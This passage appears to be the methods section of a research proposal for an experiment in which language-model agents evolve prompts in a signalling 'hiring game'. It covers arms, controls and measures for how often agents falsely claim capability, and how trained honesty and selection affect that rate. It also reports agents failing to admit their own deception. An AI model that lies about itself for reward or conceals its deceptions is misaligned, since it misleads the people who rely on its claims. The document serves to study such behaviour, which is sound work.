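The core design cannot fully test the handicap principle, because honest senders pay nothing in any of its arms. Further arms with adapting receivers should vary how much honest senders pay. In their experiment with students, Számadó and colleagues distinguished three positions. Zahavi's position is that honest senders must pay. The cost-of-lying view is that the extra cost of the signal must be lower for honest senders than for liars. They placed Grafen's model in the overlap, where both conditions must hold. The table applies these positions to the hiring game.

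| $c_H$ | $c_L$ | Full honesty according to Zahavi? | According to Grafen? | According to the cost-of-lying view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | No | No |
| 0 | 1.2 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An experiment with only the first and last arms could not distinguish the three positions, because they make the same predictions for both. The arm with $c_H = c_L = 0.6$ distinguishes Zahavi's position from the other two. Only the arm with $c_H = 0$ and $c_L = 1.2$ distinguishes Grafen's position from the cost-of-lying view.

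If the population with the equal price starts out honest and trusting, liars earn 0.4 and spread. Receivers then become less trusting, and once they accept fewer than 60% of claims, both types do better by staying silent. The population may oscillate a few times before mutation erases the initial difference in how capable and incapable senders behave, but claims should eventually become rare and reveal little about ability. At an equal price of 1.2, claims should disappear without liars spreading first.

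In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues would accept most of these predictions but still defend part of the handicap idea. They distinguish the handicap hypothesis, that signals can be honest because they cost liars more, even though they also cost honest senders something, from the handicap principle, that this is the general explanation of honest signalling. Honesty at $c_H = 0$ would count against the principle but not the hypothesis, which requires only that some honest signals work as they do in the last arm.

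Their account also suggests a more demanding arm. They point out that begging may take more out of a hungry chick than a well-fed one, because it is weaker, but the hungry chick gains so much more from food that begging is still honest. In the hiring game, suppose that pay depends partly on results, so that a job is worth 1 to a capable sender and 0.3 to an incapable one. The operator charges capable senders 0.6 for a claim and incapable ones only 0.4. If hired, capable senders gain 0.4 and liars lose 0.1, so an honest population should be stable. This would show that honesty depends on lying bringing a net loss, even if liars are charged less than honest senders.

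By the general result of Számadó and colleagues, paying capable senders 0.1 for each claim should not make an honest population less stable either.

Mutation makes false claims somewhat more common in the expensive honest arm than in the free one. When 1% of copies switch in each direction and $c_H = 0.9$, receivers accept about 95% of claims, so a capable sender gains only about 0.05 by claiming. Selection for true claims is then so weak that only about 70% of capable senders make them, compared with 97% when claims are free, so about 13% of claims are false in the expensive arm and 10% in the free one. A small difference in this direction is consistent with the cost-of-lying view, whereas the handicap principle predicts a large difference in the opposite direction.

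### Controls

**Receivers that cannot read messages.** This test shuffles the messages, so that each receiver decides about one sender after seeing another sender's message. It is the equivalent of the blind robots used by Mitri and colleagues. A sender that lies then loses 0.3 and cannot win a job by lying. With frozen receivers and the same mutation rate as before, lying should fall to about 6% of incapable senders, compared with 97% when receivers see the right messages. If lying spreads in both cases, something other than deceiving receivers is causing it to spread.

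**Random selection.** The operator chooses at random which prompts to copy, so any consistent trend must come from the rewording. Suppose the rewording model removes the instruction to lie from 5% of the prompts that contain one and adds one to 1% of the others. Under random selection, about 17% of incapable senders would end up lying. If the operator instead selected prompts by payoff and kept the receivers frozen, about 86% would lie at $c_L = 0.3$ and 6% at $c_L = 1.2$.

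For models that developers have trained to be honest, the strongest evidence of selection will come from the arms in which lying should spread. A rise to 86% could not come from a rewording model that favours honesty, while a fall from 17% to 6% would be hard to detect.

**Fully shared interests.** The operator makes incapable senders lose 0.5 when hired, so no sender benefits from a false claim. About 4% of incapable senders should still make false claims once mutation and selection balance. A much higher rate would suggest errors or habit, as in the cooperative groups where Shi found many false reports but little intention to mislead. Rubin and colleagues also used aligned interests as the comparison in their experiment.

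**Two starting populations.** Each arm should start once with 10% of incapable senders lying and once with 90%. In both starting populations, all capable senders claim and receivers accept most claims. In the core design, the two populations should end up with the same long-run averages. In the arm with $c_H = 0.9$ they may differ, because widespread lying can destroy the trust that capable senders depend on. If senders stop making claims in that arm, this does not refute the prediction that honesty is stable once it exists.

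**Meaningless messages.** In some runs, language-model agents could use an arbitrary mark instead of "I am capable", just as the students chose between neutral symbols. Training may have taught models not to make false statements about themselves, but it is unlikely to have taught them anything about the mark. If lying spreads only in the runs that use the mark, training is probably holding it back in the others.

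### What to measure

The main measure of lying is $\alpha$, the share of incapable senders that claim to be capable. The experimenter should record the number of claims separately, because $\alpha$ is also zero when no sender makes a claim. The second measure is $\beta$, the share of claims that receivers accept.

To measure reliability, one can borrow three scores from Számadó and colleagues, each a correlation between −1 and 1. Honesty is the correlation between a sender's quality and its signal, trust the correlation between the signal and the receiver's response, and accuracy the correlation between the response and the sender's quality. At the hybrid equilibrium, the hiring game gives these values:

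| $c_L$ | Honesty | Trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The higher cost of lying raises trust and accuracy but leaves honesty unchanged. Receivers earn nothing at either cost, even though their decisions are better than random, so the experimenter should measure their payoff separately. If all senders make the claim or none do, the honesty score is undefined, and the experimenter should report that claims carry no information.

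Receivers' trust alone is a poor measure of a signal's reliability. When the students' expensive signal cost every sender the same, receivers gave the resource to 79.2% of senders who used it and 51.6% of those who used the cheaper one, but their decisions were no more accurate than chance.

Arbitrary marks create a different problem, because populations may give them opposite meanings. To deal with this, Számadó and colleagues used the label "high-intensity" for whichever symbol high-quality senders used more often within each group. This guarantees some apparent honesty even if the choices are random. It would be safer to assign the labels using one half of the data and measure honesty in the other half.

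The experimenter should also record how often each prompt leads to a lie, to check for the mixture of deceptive and honest types that Kane and Zollman expect at a hybrid equilibrium. The average lying rate would be the same if every prompt made an incapable agent lie a third of the time, but the lying could then be a habit of the underlying model.

Asking the agents whether they lied is less reliable. In *Evolving Deception*, agents that revised their strategies freely or with honesty guidance recognised all the deception that the auditor found. After deception guidance, Gemini recognised only 67% of its own deception and Qwen 70%. Selection for successful lies could also make agents less likely to admit deception.

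### Results that would count against the predictions

The most basic test uses frozen receivers. If long runs from both starting populations end with lying equally common at $c_L = 0.3$ and $c_L = 1.2$, selection on payoffs is not controlling it. Either the prompts do not affect lying enough, or the rewording overwhelms selection. The other predictions are not worth testing until the experimenter knows which.

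The table gives a refuting result for each parameter, together with the main way in which training or aimed rewriting could mislead.

| Parameter | Result that would count against the prediction | How training or aimed rewriting could imitate or hide the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal price | Claims stay frequent and reliable at $c_H = c_L = 0.6$ | Trained honesty could keep incapable senders silent at any price; compare the arm with free claims |
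| Frozen or adapting receivers | At $c_L = 0.3$, lying becomes as common with adapting receivers as with frozen ones | A rewriter could make all receivers refuse at once, which ends hiring before liars respond |
| Stakes | Doubling $L$ does not reduce average lying | Senders that know $L$ might lie less because they have learned to avoid harm |
| Relatedness | Free lies are as common among clones as among strangers | Rewriting aimed at an agent's own earnings could keep lies between clones profitable |
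| Checks and fines | Halving $k$ does not reduce lying, or raising $F$ reduces it permanently | A prompt that mentions a heavy fine could discourage lying whatever the odds of a check |
| Share of capable senders | Incapable senders do not lie more as $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | Agents that know $p$ is high might wrongly assume that they are capable |
| Cost of lying | With adapting receivers, lying persists at 1.2, or falls permanently between 0.3 and 0.6 | Trained honesty could look like deterrence at 1.2 and hide the spread of lying at 0.3 |
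| Repeated partners | Lying is as common with ten further rounds at stake as with none | Models might treat a familiar partner better even when nobody remembers past lies |
| Starting share | At $c_H = 0$, the two populations stay apart over several cycles | A rewriter that restores the model's usual style could bring them together under any payoffs |

Keeping the parameter out of the prompts solves several of these problems. Selection does not require agents to know $L$, $F$ or $p$, because these values affect which prompts leave copies. Senders that know the receiver's loss, $L$, might respond to it directly. With frozen receivers, $L$ has no effect on a sender's payoff, so any fall in lying when $L$ doubles must come from something other than selection. The experimenter can therefore use the frozen-receiver arm to check that information about the stakes has not leaked into the prompts.

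Trained honesty can also limit how often agents lie. Before the first generation, the experimenter should tell incapable agents to claim the job and measure how often they do so. Suppose they lie only 20% of the time, even under the most dishonest prompt. Out of 1,000 senders, the 400 capable ones make true claims and at most 120 of the 600 incapable ones make false claims, so no more than 23% of claims are false. This is below the receivers' limit of one third, so trust should rise to 100%. The population would look as if a high cost of lying had made it nearly honest, even at $c_L = 0.3$. The hybrid equilibrium is possible only if some prompt can make incapable agents lie more than a third of the time.

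People seem to have a similar ceiling. In *Cheap Talk is not Cheap* (Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros, 2021), about half of those who could have gained by mimicking another type did not, so free messages stayed informative. In the hiring game, a ceiling of 50% would allow 300 false claims for every 400 true ones, so 43% of claims would be false. With $L = 2$, receivers would do better to refuse such claims at $G = 1$ but to accept them at $G = 2$. Whether trained honesty protects receivers therefore depends on the stakes as well as the training.

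Aimed rewriting, in which the rewriting model is shown the prompts with the highest payoffs and tries to improve on them, needs a separate set of runs because operators outside the laboratory will probably use it. Blind rewriting comes first because it isolates selection. With aimed rewriting, lying should appear sooner and trust should respond faster, but the long-run averages in the core design should stay about the same. If those averages change, the experimenter should freeze the final populations and test honest and dishonest prompts against them. A prompt that gets higher payoffs than its rivals but remains rare would show that the rewriter, rather than the payoffs, is keeping the population where it is.
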